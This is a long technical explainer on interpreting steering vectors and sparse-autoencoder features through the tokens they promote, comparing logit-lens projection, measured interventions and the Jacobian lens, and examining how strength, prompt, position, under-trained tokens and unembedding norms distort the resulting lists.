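1. Take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Run the model and store the logits of the whole vocabulary at every position.
3. Clamp the feature to a chosen activity and run the same prompts again.
4. Subtract the first set of logits from the second, and average each token's shift over all 1,024 positions.
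5. Pass the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking to a language model, which describes the feature.

The paper's introduction refers to the tokens whose probabilities change most, but the method averages logits. Anyone who reproduces it should add a probability filter or expect some rare fragments near the top of the list.

The projection multiplies by the unembedding matrix once for each feature. TokenChange does so at 1,024 positions and also runs the layers above the feature, so it takes more than a thousand times as much compute per feature, although the baseline run can be reused for every feature. The extra compute is trivial for ten features but substantial for the 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE.

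Running the intervention takes more compute than reading the weights, but the measurement includes the effects of later layers. The result still depends on the text used, and most features would normally be inactive on random prompts. For example, clamping an Arabic-script feature during an English recipe shows its effect in English recipes. Ablating it on Arabic text shows its effect where the model normally uses it, but only at its natural strength. The two experiments can produce different lists for the same feature, and the next section covers how the choice of prompt and strength affects them.

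### Why the predicted and measured lists differ

The direct effect of a direction is the part of its effect on the logits that doesn't pass through later layers. The total effect also includes what those layers add in response. Projection estimates the direct effect, while running the model with the intervention measures the total effect.

Lee and colleagues write out the relationship. If the residual stream changes by a small vector v, the output that the next attention or MLP block adds to it changes by Jv, where J is the block's Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. The stream after the block has therefore changed by v + Jv, or (I + J)v, where I is the identity matrix. After two blocks the change is

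(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The first term is the direct effect. The next two each pass through one block, and the last passes through both. The logit lens keeps only the first term. The number of terms doubles with every block. GPT-2 small has 11 layers after the first, each with two blocks, so a feature written after the first layer has 2²² paths to the output, or about 4.2 million, while one written just before the last layer has four. Many paths contribute almost nothing, but the count helps explain why projection works better late in the network.

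For example, suppose a researcher adds a direction that means "France", and projection gives +1 for " France" and 0 for " Paris". On a prompt that asks for a capital city, a later MLP block responds to the direction by adding 1.5 to the logit of " Paris" and subtracting 0.8 from " France". The total effect is +0.2 for " France" and +1.5 for " Paris". Projection therefore ranks " France" first while the experiment ranks " Paris" first, even though both calculations are correct. If the block had instead subtracted 1 from " France" and left " Paris" unchanged, the intervention would have had no total effect on either logit, despite the projected +1 for " France".

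The final normalisation also changes the logits of tokens unrelated to the direction. Suppose the final residual-stream vector has length 100 and the intervention adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The length rises to 111.8, so the normalisation shrinks the original vector's contribution to every logit by 10.6%. A logit of 20 drops to 17.9 and a logit of 5 drops to 4.5, even if the added vector has no component along either token's unembedding column. The most likely tokens' logits fall the most, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the intervention suppresses those tokens.

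Normalisation also hides part of an ablation's effect. Suppose a token's logit is 12, of which one attention head contributes 3 and the rest of the network 9. Removing the head's output shortens the final vector from 111.8 to 100, so normalisation scales up what remains by 11.8%. The logit falls to 10.1, a loss of 1.9 instead of the head's direct effect of 3. The rescaling hides about a third of the direct effect, even though no other component changes its behaviour.

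When a head is ablated, later components can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. If later heads restore 70% of the loss, a head with a direct effect of 3 logits has a total effect of only 0.9 logits. A list made by ablation would then understate what the head normally contributes, but it would correctly show what happens when the head is removed.

A researcher can separate the explanations by running the intervention a second time while holding the outputs of all later attention and MLP blocks at their baseline values. The change that remains is the direct effect, including the final normalisation. The difference between the two runs is due to the later layers. If the projected tokens appear in the second run but not the first, the projection gave the direct effect correctly and the later layers cancelled it. If they appear in neither, the problem is probably the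 normalisation or the choice of vector.

### Where projection breaks down

Projected lists are worst in the early layers. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Lee and colleagues report a projected list that includes " resil", ">>>>>>>>", " Haram", "ried" and " biologist". Their method, Query Lens, keeps the terms for the later blocks, using Jacobians calculated on a reference input. For the same feature, it returns " forestry", " deforestation", " forests" and " WWF". A feature in a middle layer of Gemma-3-1B promotes first names such as " Nicky", " Rhonda" and " Pablo", although its projection mixes fragments from several languages.

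A sensible-looking list could still be wrong, so they also compared each method's top 25 tokens with the 25 that rose most when they clamped the feature. They used 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and tested 100 features per layer in every layer or a sample of layers of four small models. The table gives the percentage of the measured 25 that each method listed, averaged over layers. TokenChange's figure for each model is from the best of three clamp settings.

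| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 12.6 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Ablation | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| TokenChange | 13.6 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Query Lens | 15.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

These numbers are low. On GPT-2 small, projection found about three of the 25 tokens and Query Lens about four. Both methods still did far better than chance, which would give an overlap of about 0.05% with a vocabulary of 50,000. Query Lens beat projection in all four models, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the two larger ones. Its relative advantage grew with distance from the output, as expected if the missing terms cause the problem.

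However, the missing terms can't explain all of the disagreement, because TokenChange includes them and did little better. The likely cause is how Lee and colleagues ranked the measured tokens. They counted how many places each token climbed in the model's output, which exaggerates tiny shifts in implausible tokens. TokenChange averages logits on other prompts and at other strengths, so it would also miss many of these tokens. A comparison that left out implausible tokens might well show more agreement for every method. Running the model also doesn't produce one definitive list. The tokens that depended most on a feature when it was ablated overlapped less with the clamping list than the projected tokens did.

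Liu and Deng tested the narrower question of whether removing a feature changes the logit of its top projected token at all. They selected features whose projected lists looked coherent, using three automatic criteria: similar spelling among the top ten tokens, similar embeddings, and scores concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes " freezer", " ice" and " coldest", and another promotes " Ex", "EX", " exh" and "exc", which are spelled alike but share no obvious meaning. They then ablated about 100 features per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and recorded how far its top projected token's logit moved.

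In Gemma-2-9B the median change was 0.8 logits in a middle layer and 7.1 near the output. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 1.2 halfway through the network and 4.6 near the end. Removing a similarly sized feature with an incoherent list from the same position typically changed the same token's logit by about 0.1 or less. This is good evidence that a coherent projection contains information about the feature's effect. But the test is easy to pass, because it covers only one token per feature, ignores whether the logit rose or fell, and measures the comparison feature on a token it was not expected to affect.

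The share of features with coherent projections depends on both the model and the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none pass the three criteria in the first layers, but more than half do in the last. In Gemma-2, the share is high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so an early feature that represents the current word also projects onto that word. A coherent list from an early Gemma layer may therefore describe what the model has just read. Such features can still affect the output, since removing them at layer 5 moved the top token's logit by a median of 1.4.

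Some features have no fixed list of output tokens that they affect. Liu and Deng identified features that mainly affect attention in the next layer, by changing which earlier positions a head draws information from. Ablating these features changed the head's attention pattern more than ablating features of similar size did, with a median ratio of at least 40 in each layer they tested. Such a feature's effect on the output depends on what those earlier positions contain, so projecting its direction can't reveal that effect.

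### Averaging the later layers' response

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that accounts for the later layers without running every intervention separately. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to argue that models keep a small set of concepts available for reasoning and report, but the lens can also be used to predict which tokens a direction promotes.

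For a layer ℓ, they take a prompt and work out how a tiny change to the residual stream at position t would change the final-layer vector at position t itself and at every later position t′. Each pair of positions gives one Jacobian. They average these over all pairs and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and over all t′ ≥ t

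The method produces one matrix, J_ℓ, per layer. To read an activation h, it computes J_ℓh, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and sorts the tokens by logit. A steering vector or SAE direction can take the place of h. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, because little computation remains.

Averaging the Jacobian over prompts is meant to separate the tokens a direction generally disposes the model to output from its effect on a particular prompt. In the France example, the direction's effect on the capital prompt was +1.5 for " Paris" and +0.2 for " France". Suppose that one prompt in ten is like this, while in the other nine the later layers strengthen " France" to +1.5 and have no effect on " Paris". The averages are then 1.37 for " France" and 0.15 for " Paris". The average therefore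 labels the direction "France", although the Jacobian from the capital prompt alone would label it "Paris". "France" is the right description of the direction in general, but it poorly predicts the effect of intervening on the capital prompt. A Jacobian from that prompt, or running the intervention on it, would give a better prediction.

The average includes later positions because models often work things out before they need them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, illustrates this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it would make no sense as the next word, and uses it four tokens later. According to the review, versions of the lens that include only the present position slightly outperform the logit lens in the paper's quantitative tests, and most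 of the full lens's advantage comes from the later positions.

A token can therefore rank high in a Jacobian lens list without shifting in the next-token comparison. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the lens direction for "lightning" while the model read the prompt. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but not earlier in its answer. Measuring the shift only at the first word of the answer would have made the lens reading look false.

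The one-off calculation takes a lot of compute because a full Jacobian needs one backward pass (a run of the network in reverse, to obtain derivatives) for each entry of the residual-stream vector. With 5,000 entries and 1,000 prompts, that makes 5 million passes. The reviewer found that 10 prompts of 128 tokens seem to work well, which reduces the number to 50,000 short passes. Every later reading at that layer takes almost no compute, so the method is worth using to read thousands of directions but not to read three.

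Gurnee and colleagues report that readings from roughly the first third of the network are noisy and largely uninterpretable. The Jacobian lens lets one read a list from the weights at more layers, but not at those where Lee and colleagues found the logit lens weakest.

### Ranking tokens or breaking the direction into parts

The Jacobian lens gives each token a vector in the residual stream, which is the token's unembedding column mapped back through the average Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues use these vectors in two ways. The simpler way is to take the inner product of each token's vector with the direction and sort the tokens by the result. Ignoring normalisation, each inner product is the average change in that token's logit that a small step along the direction would cause.

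The alternative, which Gurnee and colleagues call sparse decomposition, is to rebuild the direction as a sum of a few token vectors with positive weights, usually no more than 25. The algorithm, gradient pursuit, picks the token vector that best matches the direction, adjusts the weights, and then picks the best match for the remainder.

In one example, three token vectors have length 1. Those for " ocean" and " sea" are similar, with an inner product of 0.9, and the one for " law" is at right angles to both. The direction " ocean" plus 0.6 times " law" has inner products of 1 with " ocean", 0.9 with " sea" and 0.6 with " law". In a real vocabulary, tokens such as " oceans", " Sea" and " marine" would also outrank " law", so someone who read only the top five would miss one of the direction's two components. The decomposition picks " ocean" first. After it accounts for " ocean", only the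 " law" component remains, so it picks " law" next.

The decomposition is better for naming what went into a direction, but it's the wrong list for predicting which tokens will change. It leaves out " sea", for example, even though adding the direction raises " sea" by 0.9 per unit. The decomposition's weights can't be negative, so it also leaves out suppressed tokens, and finding them would require decomposing the reversed direction. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary.

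Neither reading captures most of a direction. Gurnee and colleagues took vectors for many concepts and split each into the part that 16 token vectors could rebuild and the remainder. The rebuilt part typically made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to swap its choice for a different one, scaling all the changes to the same size. Swapping along the rebuilt part put the new answer among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the pure token vectors and 5% for the remainder. The small readable part therefore matters most for which word the model says, though the model may use the rest for things that don't come up in this task.

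### Objections to the Jacobian lens

The invited review is favourable, and the reviewer reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different company. The reviewer still expects many false positives, both from the method and from people misreading it, and recommends using it to generate hypotheses. A concept also needs its own token to appear in the list. Many models split numbers into single digits, so an intermediate result of twenty-two might have a direction in the residual stream but no entry in the vocabulary. The reviewer expects such errors to do more harm in interventions than in readings, because steering along a slightly wrong vector also amplifies the wrong part.

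Not every replication has worked. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers a 2019 model far smaller than the recent Anthropic models that Gurnee and colleagues tested. It therefore remains unclear how small or old a model can be before the method stops working.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) gives a mathematical analysis that helps explain why the lens fails early in the network. It compares the average Jacobian with the best straight-line fit, the matrix that predicts the average of present and later final-layer vectors from an activation with the least squared error. The paper uses a result by the statistician Charles Stein to show that the two matrices are identical if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions).

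When inputs don't follow a bell curve, the average slope of the rest of the network can give the wrong estimate of an intervention's effect. Suppose the rest of the network cubes a single number. If the inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fit line are both 3. If the inputs instead always lie close to −1 or +1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fit line has a slope of only 1. An intervention that moves an input from −1 to +1 changes the output by 2, while the average slope would predict a change of 6.

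Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error, the network's curvature and the departure from a bell curve, in the open model Qwen3-8B. Both were smaller in layers closer to the output. This fits the noisy readings from the first third of the network, and it suggests that more prompts wouldn't fix them, because the error comes from replacing a curved function with a straight one.

The analysis is hard to reconcile with the reviewer's explanation of why the lens works. The reviewer argues that derivatives work better than regression because regression also picks up associations. A passage about basketball predicts many things that the model will compute later, but an infinitesimal change to "basketball" doesn't trigger those computations. The reviewer gives the same reason for why the tuned lens, an earlier method that fits a linear map for each layer, does worse. But if activations were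 Gaussian, the average derivative and the regression would be the same matrix, and there would be no advantage to explain. So either activations are far from Gaussian, or the advantage has another source. The later positions are a good candidate, since the tuned lens is fitted only to the output at the present position.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours, and others include one of a few positions that influence much of the later text or draw on much of the earlier text. The lens recovered the correct intermediate concepts better when they built it from only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians. They describe the work as unfinished, but it suggests that a lens reading mostly concerns the next few tokens and a few special positions, even though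 the formula weights all later positions equally.

Finally, the average depends on the text used to compute it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows that two lenses that differ only in the text used to fit them can give different tokens for the same activation. The logit lens avoids this because it needs no text. Gurnee and colleagues found their qualitative results robust to the number of prompts, but a thousand prompts from one kind of text may still share its biases. Since ten short prompts seem to be enough, fitting a second lens on, say, computer code takes little work. Tokens that appear in only one of the two lists are less trustworthy.

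## How do strength, prompt and position alter the list?

Changing the strength, prompt, layer or position of an intervention can put different tokens at the top of the list. The theory is best developed for strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how each token's probability changes as a steering vector is scaled up. They found that most tokens' probabilities rise, peak and then fall, so a list taken at one strength shows only one point in each token's progression.

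### Why most tokens rise and then fall

The proofs cover a simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into concepts, which are non-overlapping sets of tokens of equal size, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Every context contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any. Each token has one probability after every context from its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. The model has no layers. It stores a vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. The proofs assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the data exactly.

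Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of tokens. What the simplification buys is an exact formula. They build the steering vector by averaging the vectors of contexts from the target concept and subtracting the average for other contexts. Adding it at strength α then changes the probability of token z from p(z) to

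p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(y) exp(αM(y))

where the sum runs over all tokens y. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the target contexts minus its average after the other contexts. The paper calls this the token's log-odds, although it compares two sets of contexts and isn't the logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is positive for every target token and zero or negative for every off-target token.

By the small-shift rule for probabilities, a small increase in strength raises the probability of tokens whose log-odds are above the average, weighted by current probabilities, and lowers the probability of those below it. As strength grows, probability moves to tokens with high log-odds, so this average rises, and a token starts to lose probability once the average passes its log-odds. Off-target tokens have lower log-odds than target tokens, so they peak at a lower strength. Some peak at a negative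 strength, so their probability only falls as positive strength increases. The tokens with the highest log-odds gain probability with every increase in strength, and those with the lowest lose it.

For example, suppose a model has read a mournful sentence, and a researcher adds a vector built from joyful texts minus mournful ones. The table gives each token's probability and its change from the baseline in percentage points.

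| Token | Log-odds | Strength 0 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " sad" | −1 | 70.0% | 56.0% (−14.0) | 12.4% (−57.6) | 0.2% (−69.8) |
| " the" | 0 | 25.0% | 33.0% (+8.0) | 32.8% (+7.8) | 4.2% (−20.8) |
| " happy" | 1 | 4.9% | 10.7% (+5.8) | 47.6% (+42.7) | 45.2% (+40.3) |
| " ecstatic" | 2 | 0.1% | 0.4% (+0.3) | 7.2% (+7.1) | 50.4% (+50.3) |

The token that gains the most probability is " the" at strength 0.5, " happy" at strength 2 and " ecstatic" at strength 4. The probability of " the" peaks at 39% near strength 1.3, even though its logit doesn't change, and the probability of " happy" peaks at 59% near strength 2.9. The tokens " happy" and " ecstatic" swap places in the list at a strength of about 3.8.

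Sorting by log-probability shift avoids the swap. In the simplified model, it ranks tokens by their log-odds, so " ecstatic" comes first at every positive strength. A probability filter makes the list depend partly on strength again. With a 1% minimum on the larger of the two probabilities, " ecstatic" is missing at strength 0.5 but tops the list at strength 2. In a real transformer, even the unfiltered order can change, because later layers and the final normalisation don't respond in proportion to strength.

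The probability of a whole concept changes more simply with strength than that of a single token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the average probability of the target tokens always rises with strength, along a roughly S-shaped curve. In the example, the combined probability of " happy" and " ecstatic" rises from 5% to 96%, even though " happy" is already falling by the end. If an off-target concept, such as " the", contains neither the token with the highest log-odds nor the one with the lowest, its probability falls towards zero at large strengths in either direction. The theorem's formula and proof both give this limit of zero, although the paper's discussion describes a return to the unsteered value.

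Early-peaking neighbours might explain a result in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), which tests SAE features in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, it answered soccer and also mentioned basketball, but not tennis. At a coefficient of 2, it wrote about tennis. The theorem would predict this if soccer is an off-target token that peaks early, but Ronge and colleagues recorded only the generated text for this prompt, so there is no curve to check.

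### What a very strong intervention measures

In the simplified model, an extremely strong vector gives all the probability to the tokens with the highest log-odds. Real transformers end up elsewhere because they normalise their activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

LN(h + αv + R(α))W

where h is the residual stream at the steered layer, v is the steering vector and R(α) is everything the later layers add. Every later block normalises its input, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, while αv keeps growing. If h and R(α) together have length 100 and αv has length 1,000, the final vector points within 6° of v. In the limit, the logits become LN(v)W.

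At extreme strength, the steered output no longer depends on the prompt, and its formula becomes the one for projecting the vector onto the vocabulary. Sorting tokens by their steered probability therefore returns the projected list. Since both lists come from the same calculation, their agreement is no evidence that the projection correctly predicts the intervention's effect. Sorting by shift from the unsteered baseline hides this problem without removing it. The lists will differ a little, but only because the baseline varies between prompts.

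A researcher who wants independent evidence from running the model therefore has to use moderate intervention strengths, at which the prompt and later layers still affect the result.

### How well real models follow the theory

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, a separate model wrote 500 texts expressing it. The steering vector was usually the average activation on those texts minus the average on 500 texts that the tested model generated from an empty prompt. They added the vector at every prompt position and tracked the tokens that were most likely at strength 200.

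Most of these tokens rose, peaked and fell, and a few kept rising. The same pattern appeared when the researchers steered only the last token and when they built the vector from only ten texts of each kind. However, choosing tokens by their probability at strength 200 leaves out any token that peaked early and disappeared. The plots for positive strengths are therefore good evidence that concept tokens peak, but weak evidence about how many off-target tokens rise and fall before them. The theory was also worse at predicting which tokens dominate. The tokens with the most extreme log-odds dominated when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers.

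The ten most likely tokens at strength 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. For lying, they included "absurd", "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual", which would be hard to label without already knowing the concept. These examples are selections pooled across models and contain only whole words, so a single model's list would look messier. At such a high strength, they also probably reflect the vectors' projections more than the models' behavior under ordinary steering.

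Early layers were the main exception. Tokens there still rose and fell, but the dominant ones were less often related to the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that steering is known to work less well in early layers. The large-strength limit suggests a more specific reason. Projections from early layers often consist of unrelated fragments, so a list at strength 200 should too if it is close to the projection.

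They also sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a language model judge whether each contained the concept. The share of positive judgements mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. But in some layers and over some ranges of strength, a punctuation mark such as "-" or "." became the most likely token and the text degenerated. The simplified model cannot account for this, because its target concept can only become more likely. A researcher who tested only one strength inside such a range would see punctuation at the top of the list and might conclude that the vector had failed.

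The judge caused another dip. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose early, dropped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge had accepted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of that rise. It is easy to make the same mistake when labelling a list of tokens from a weak intervention.

In experiments with 100 concepts, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, found that as steering strength increased, the share of responses that expressed the concept rose to a peak and then declined, while the share of corrupted responses kept growing. This differs from the S-shaped curve, probably because of the scoring. Their judge had to choose one label for each response, so broken text full of concept words could count as corrupted. The judge in the other study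 accepted any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. At high strength, a token list can likewise keep looking better while the text becomes useless.

### Different prompts, different lists

In the simplified model, the prompt affects only the baseline probabilities, but that is enough to reorder a list. In the example, " happy" starts out 49 times as likely as " ecstatic", and the two become equally likely at a strength of ln 49, or about 3.9. On a prompt where " happy" starts out only five times as likely, they become equally likely at ln 5, or about 1.6. At strength 2, " happy" would still be more likely on the first prompt, but " ecstatic" would be more likely on the second, although the vector changes their logits by the same amounts on both.

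Gao and colleagues tested whether similar prompts respond to similar strengths. For each test question, they compared the model's activations with and without an added instruction to use a concept. They then steered the model and recorded the strength at which the concept first appeared. If similar prompts respond alike, questions with similar activation differences should need similar strengths. In Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from 2024, the correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experiment measured the strength at which a concept appears in the text, not which tokens carry it. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to assume a strength chosen on one prompt will suit another.

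Gao and colleagues attribute the variation to geometry. A steering vector never points exactly along the change needed for a particular prompt, and its component at right angles to that change can help or hinder, depending on the other concepts involved. When they removed this component, both the concept and corrupted output appeared at higher strengths. They argue that the component's size can be measured, but that its effect on a given prompt can't be predicted from the needed change and the vector alone. If they're right, one prompt would not be sufficient, however carefully the vector was built.

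The prompt also affects which tokens an intervention can noticeably change. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature in layer 29 whose automatic label was "references to coffee". Their prompt described a funeral at which five people "lowered the", and the unsteered model went on to write about a coffin. With the feature at a coefficient of −20, the model avoided "coffin" and used other words such as "casket". The feature apparently responds to the fragment "coff". If they had tested only prompts about drinks, a fall in " coffee" would have seemed to confirm the label.

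Ronge and colleagues say they hand-picked these cases, so we can't tell from them how common such features are. But the cases show that the prompts should include some that could prove the label wrong.

### Layer and position

Ronge and colleagues' qualitative impression was that steering Llama 3.1 8B worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers, and had little influence in late layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, however, got mostly concept-related tokens when they steered the last layer. The two findings are compatible if late layers need more strength, since most of Ronge and colleagues' reported coefficients lie between 1 and 20, on a different scale from the 200 used for the token lists. A weak response in a late layer may therefore mean that the intervention was too small, and sweeping the strength can test this.

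Position has a large effect on how much strength an intervention needs. Gao and colleagues added the same kind of steering vector at four sets of positions and looked for the smallest coefficient at which a majority of responses became corrupted:

| Positions that receive the vector | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt and output token | 3 | 3 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
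| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every output token | 50 | 80 |

The breaking point is a coefficient of 5 when every prompt token receives the vector, but 50 or 80 when only the last token does. A reader can therefore infer little from a coefficient of 5 without knowing which positions received the vector.

A next-token list also depends on which positions the researcher steers. If they steer only the output tokens, the first one can't change, because the model predicts it from the unaltered prompt. A list taken at the end of the prompt would therefore contain only zeros, even though the vector changes the rest of the response.

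The large-strength limit also depends on position, because it applies where the vector is added directly to the residual stream. A vector added only at "um" in the Colosseum prompt can reach the final position only through attention, and the attention layers normalise their input. However strong the vector is, it never makes up most of the residual stream at the final position, so the output there doesn't have to converge to the vector's projection. A very high strength is still a poor choice for an intervention at an earlier position, because it pushes the model far from its normal activations.

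### Choosing strengths that can be compared

To choose a steering strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the point at which the model clearly degenerates, for instance because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or because the prompt stops mattering. The second sign is easy to check by steering two unrelated prompts and computing the KL divergence between their outputs, which approaches zero as the prompt loses its effect. Below that point, they would pick the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss of prediction quality within a set limit.

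Someone who wants to interpret the vector should keep the results from every strength tested. Eight or ten strengths, each perhaps 1.5 times the last, are enough to show which tokens peak early and which keep rising. The weakest settings help show where the model responds linearly, so that doubling the strength doubles every centred logit shift. Beyond that range, the later layers or the final normalisation have begun to change the list.

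Comparing two interventions at the same coefficient is rarely fair. Taimeskhanov and colleagues read tokens at strength 200 for ordinary steering vectors but at 2,000 for normalised ones. Ronge and colleagues used a coefficient of 2 for a coffee feature and 15 for one about hypothetical statements. Giving both vectors the same length doesn't make the comparison fair either, as the random and anger vectors in GPT-2 XL showed.

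It's better to match interventions by how much they change the output. The researcher adjusts each strength until the average KL divergence from the baseline to the steered output, over the same prompts, reaches the same value, and only then compares the lists. The theory helps with the search. For small strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering raises the cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the actual next token) by

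½ × α² × the variance of the log-odds

with the variance taken under the unsteered probabilities and averaged over contexts. In a perfectly trained model, this increase is exactly that average KL divergence. Doubling a small strength should therefore quadruple the divergence. If one vector produces 0.01 at strength 1 and another produces 0.04, halving the strength of the more powerful one should bring them roughly level.

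In the four-token example, the formula gives 0.041 at strength 0.5, where the true divergence is 0.048. At strength 2, it gives 0.66, but the true value is 1.03, so stronger interventions need a direct search. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test matching by KL, which equalises only the amount of change.

Once strengths are matched, the researcher can count the prompts on which each token stays near the top. If " happy" is among the top 20 on 45 of 50 varied prompts and " the" on only six, " happy" is much more likely to be an effect of the vector. The count is only informative at moderate strengths. At very high strengths, every prompt gives almost the same steered output, so nearly every token on the list would stay there whatever the prompt.

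## Which tokens move for reasons unrelated to the intended concept?

A token can rise a long way because it rarely appeared in training, its unembedding column has a large norm, the intervention made the model's predictions less confident overall, or the steering vector contains more than the intended concept. Repeating the experiment doesn't rule out these causes, because the change in the token's logit is real and will recur. Each cause does leave a recognisable pattern in the list of tokens. Corrections exist, but all of them can also remove genuine effects of the intended concept.

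### Tokens the model barely saw

Developers usually build the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often on different text. As a result, some tokens in the vocabulary rarely or never occur in the training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found these under-trained or "glitch" tokens in all 24 open models they examined, typically making up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Examples include " RandomRedditor" in GPT-2 XL and " ForCanBeConverted" in Llama 3. Even 0.1% of a 100,000-token vocabulary is 100 tokens, more than enough to fill a top-20 list.

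Untrained tokens tend to move together because training pushes their unembedding columns in a similar direction. Each training step raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers the others. If token i is never correct, each step subtracts a small multiple of pᵢh from its column, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives the token and h is the normalised final vector. Every untrained token goes through nearly the same subtractions, so their columns all drift away from the average h. Land and Bartolo suggest that this shared direction lets the model give all of them very negative logits at once.

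Anything that weakens the average component of the final vector therefore raises the logits of all untrained tokens. If normalisation shrinks the original vector's contribution by 10.6%, as in an earlier example, an untrained token's logit rises from −20 to −17.9, whatever concept the added vector represents. That increase could put the token at the top of a list of logit shifts.

If the same odd fragments appear in the lists for unrelated interventions, they are probably under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo's test can check this. They average the unembedding columns of tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as unused placeholders or byte values that standard text encoding doesn't use. The suspects are the tokens with the smallest cosine distance from that average. For models with separate input and output matrices, Land and Bartolo instead pick the tokens with the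 shortest input vectors. They then prompt the model to repeat each suspect, and confirm those to which it gives a probability below 1%.

In most models, only the most suspicious 2% of tokens were tested. In the open model OLMo, the whole vocabulary was also tested, and 191 tokens failed, compared with 175 from the 2% shortlist, so the shortlist catches most of them. The reference tokens are a weaker point because someone has to choose them by hand. *MUTANT* (2025) avoided this by adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary that never appeared in the training data, but only someone who trains the model can add them.

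Not every strange cluster consists of under-trained tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes groups of ethically concerning vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B that lie along some of the strongest directions of the unembedding matrix. The paper attributes these groups to text that was too common in the training data, so a test for under-trained tokens would probably miss them.

### Tokens with long unembedding columns

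Ignoring normalisation, the direct effect of an added vector on a token's logit is the product of the vector's length, the length of the token's unembedding column, and the cosine of the angle between the vector and the column. The logits of tokens with long columns therefore shift more, both up and down.

Column length strongly affects which tokens appear at the ends of a list. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary have columns 50% longer than the rest. If the added vector is random, so that the shifts in each group follow a bell curve, those 1,000 tokens will fill about seven of the top 20 places on average. If their columns are twice as long as the rest, they will fill 18 or 19.

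*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that Jacobian lens lists may contain so much English because English tokens are more common and so may have slightly longer columns, and a top-k list favours tokens whose scores vary most. This was a guess, but there is some evidence for it. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the longest 5% of columns in several models and calculated what share of each script's tokens fell in that group. Without any bias, each share would be about 5%.

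| Model | Chinese and Japanese | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.74% | 4.61% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.38% | 5.95% | 1.34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94% | 5.04% | 2.40% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.00% | 7.00% | 0.00% |

Latin-script tokens are over-represented relative to other scripts in all four models. But Latin script also covers French and Vietnamese, and in Qwen3-8B the Chinese and Japanese tokens have the larger advantage. Which language a list favours depends on the model, so it helps to sort each model's columns by length once and keep a list of the longest few hundred. If the same tokens from that list appear at the top for some vectors and at the bottom for others, column length is the likely reason.

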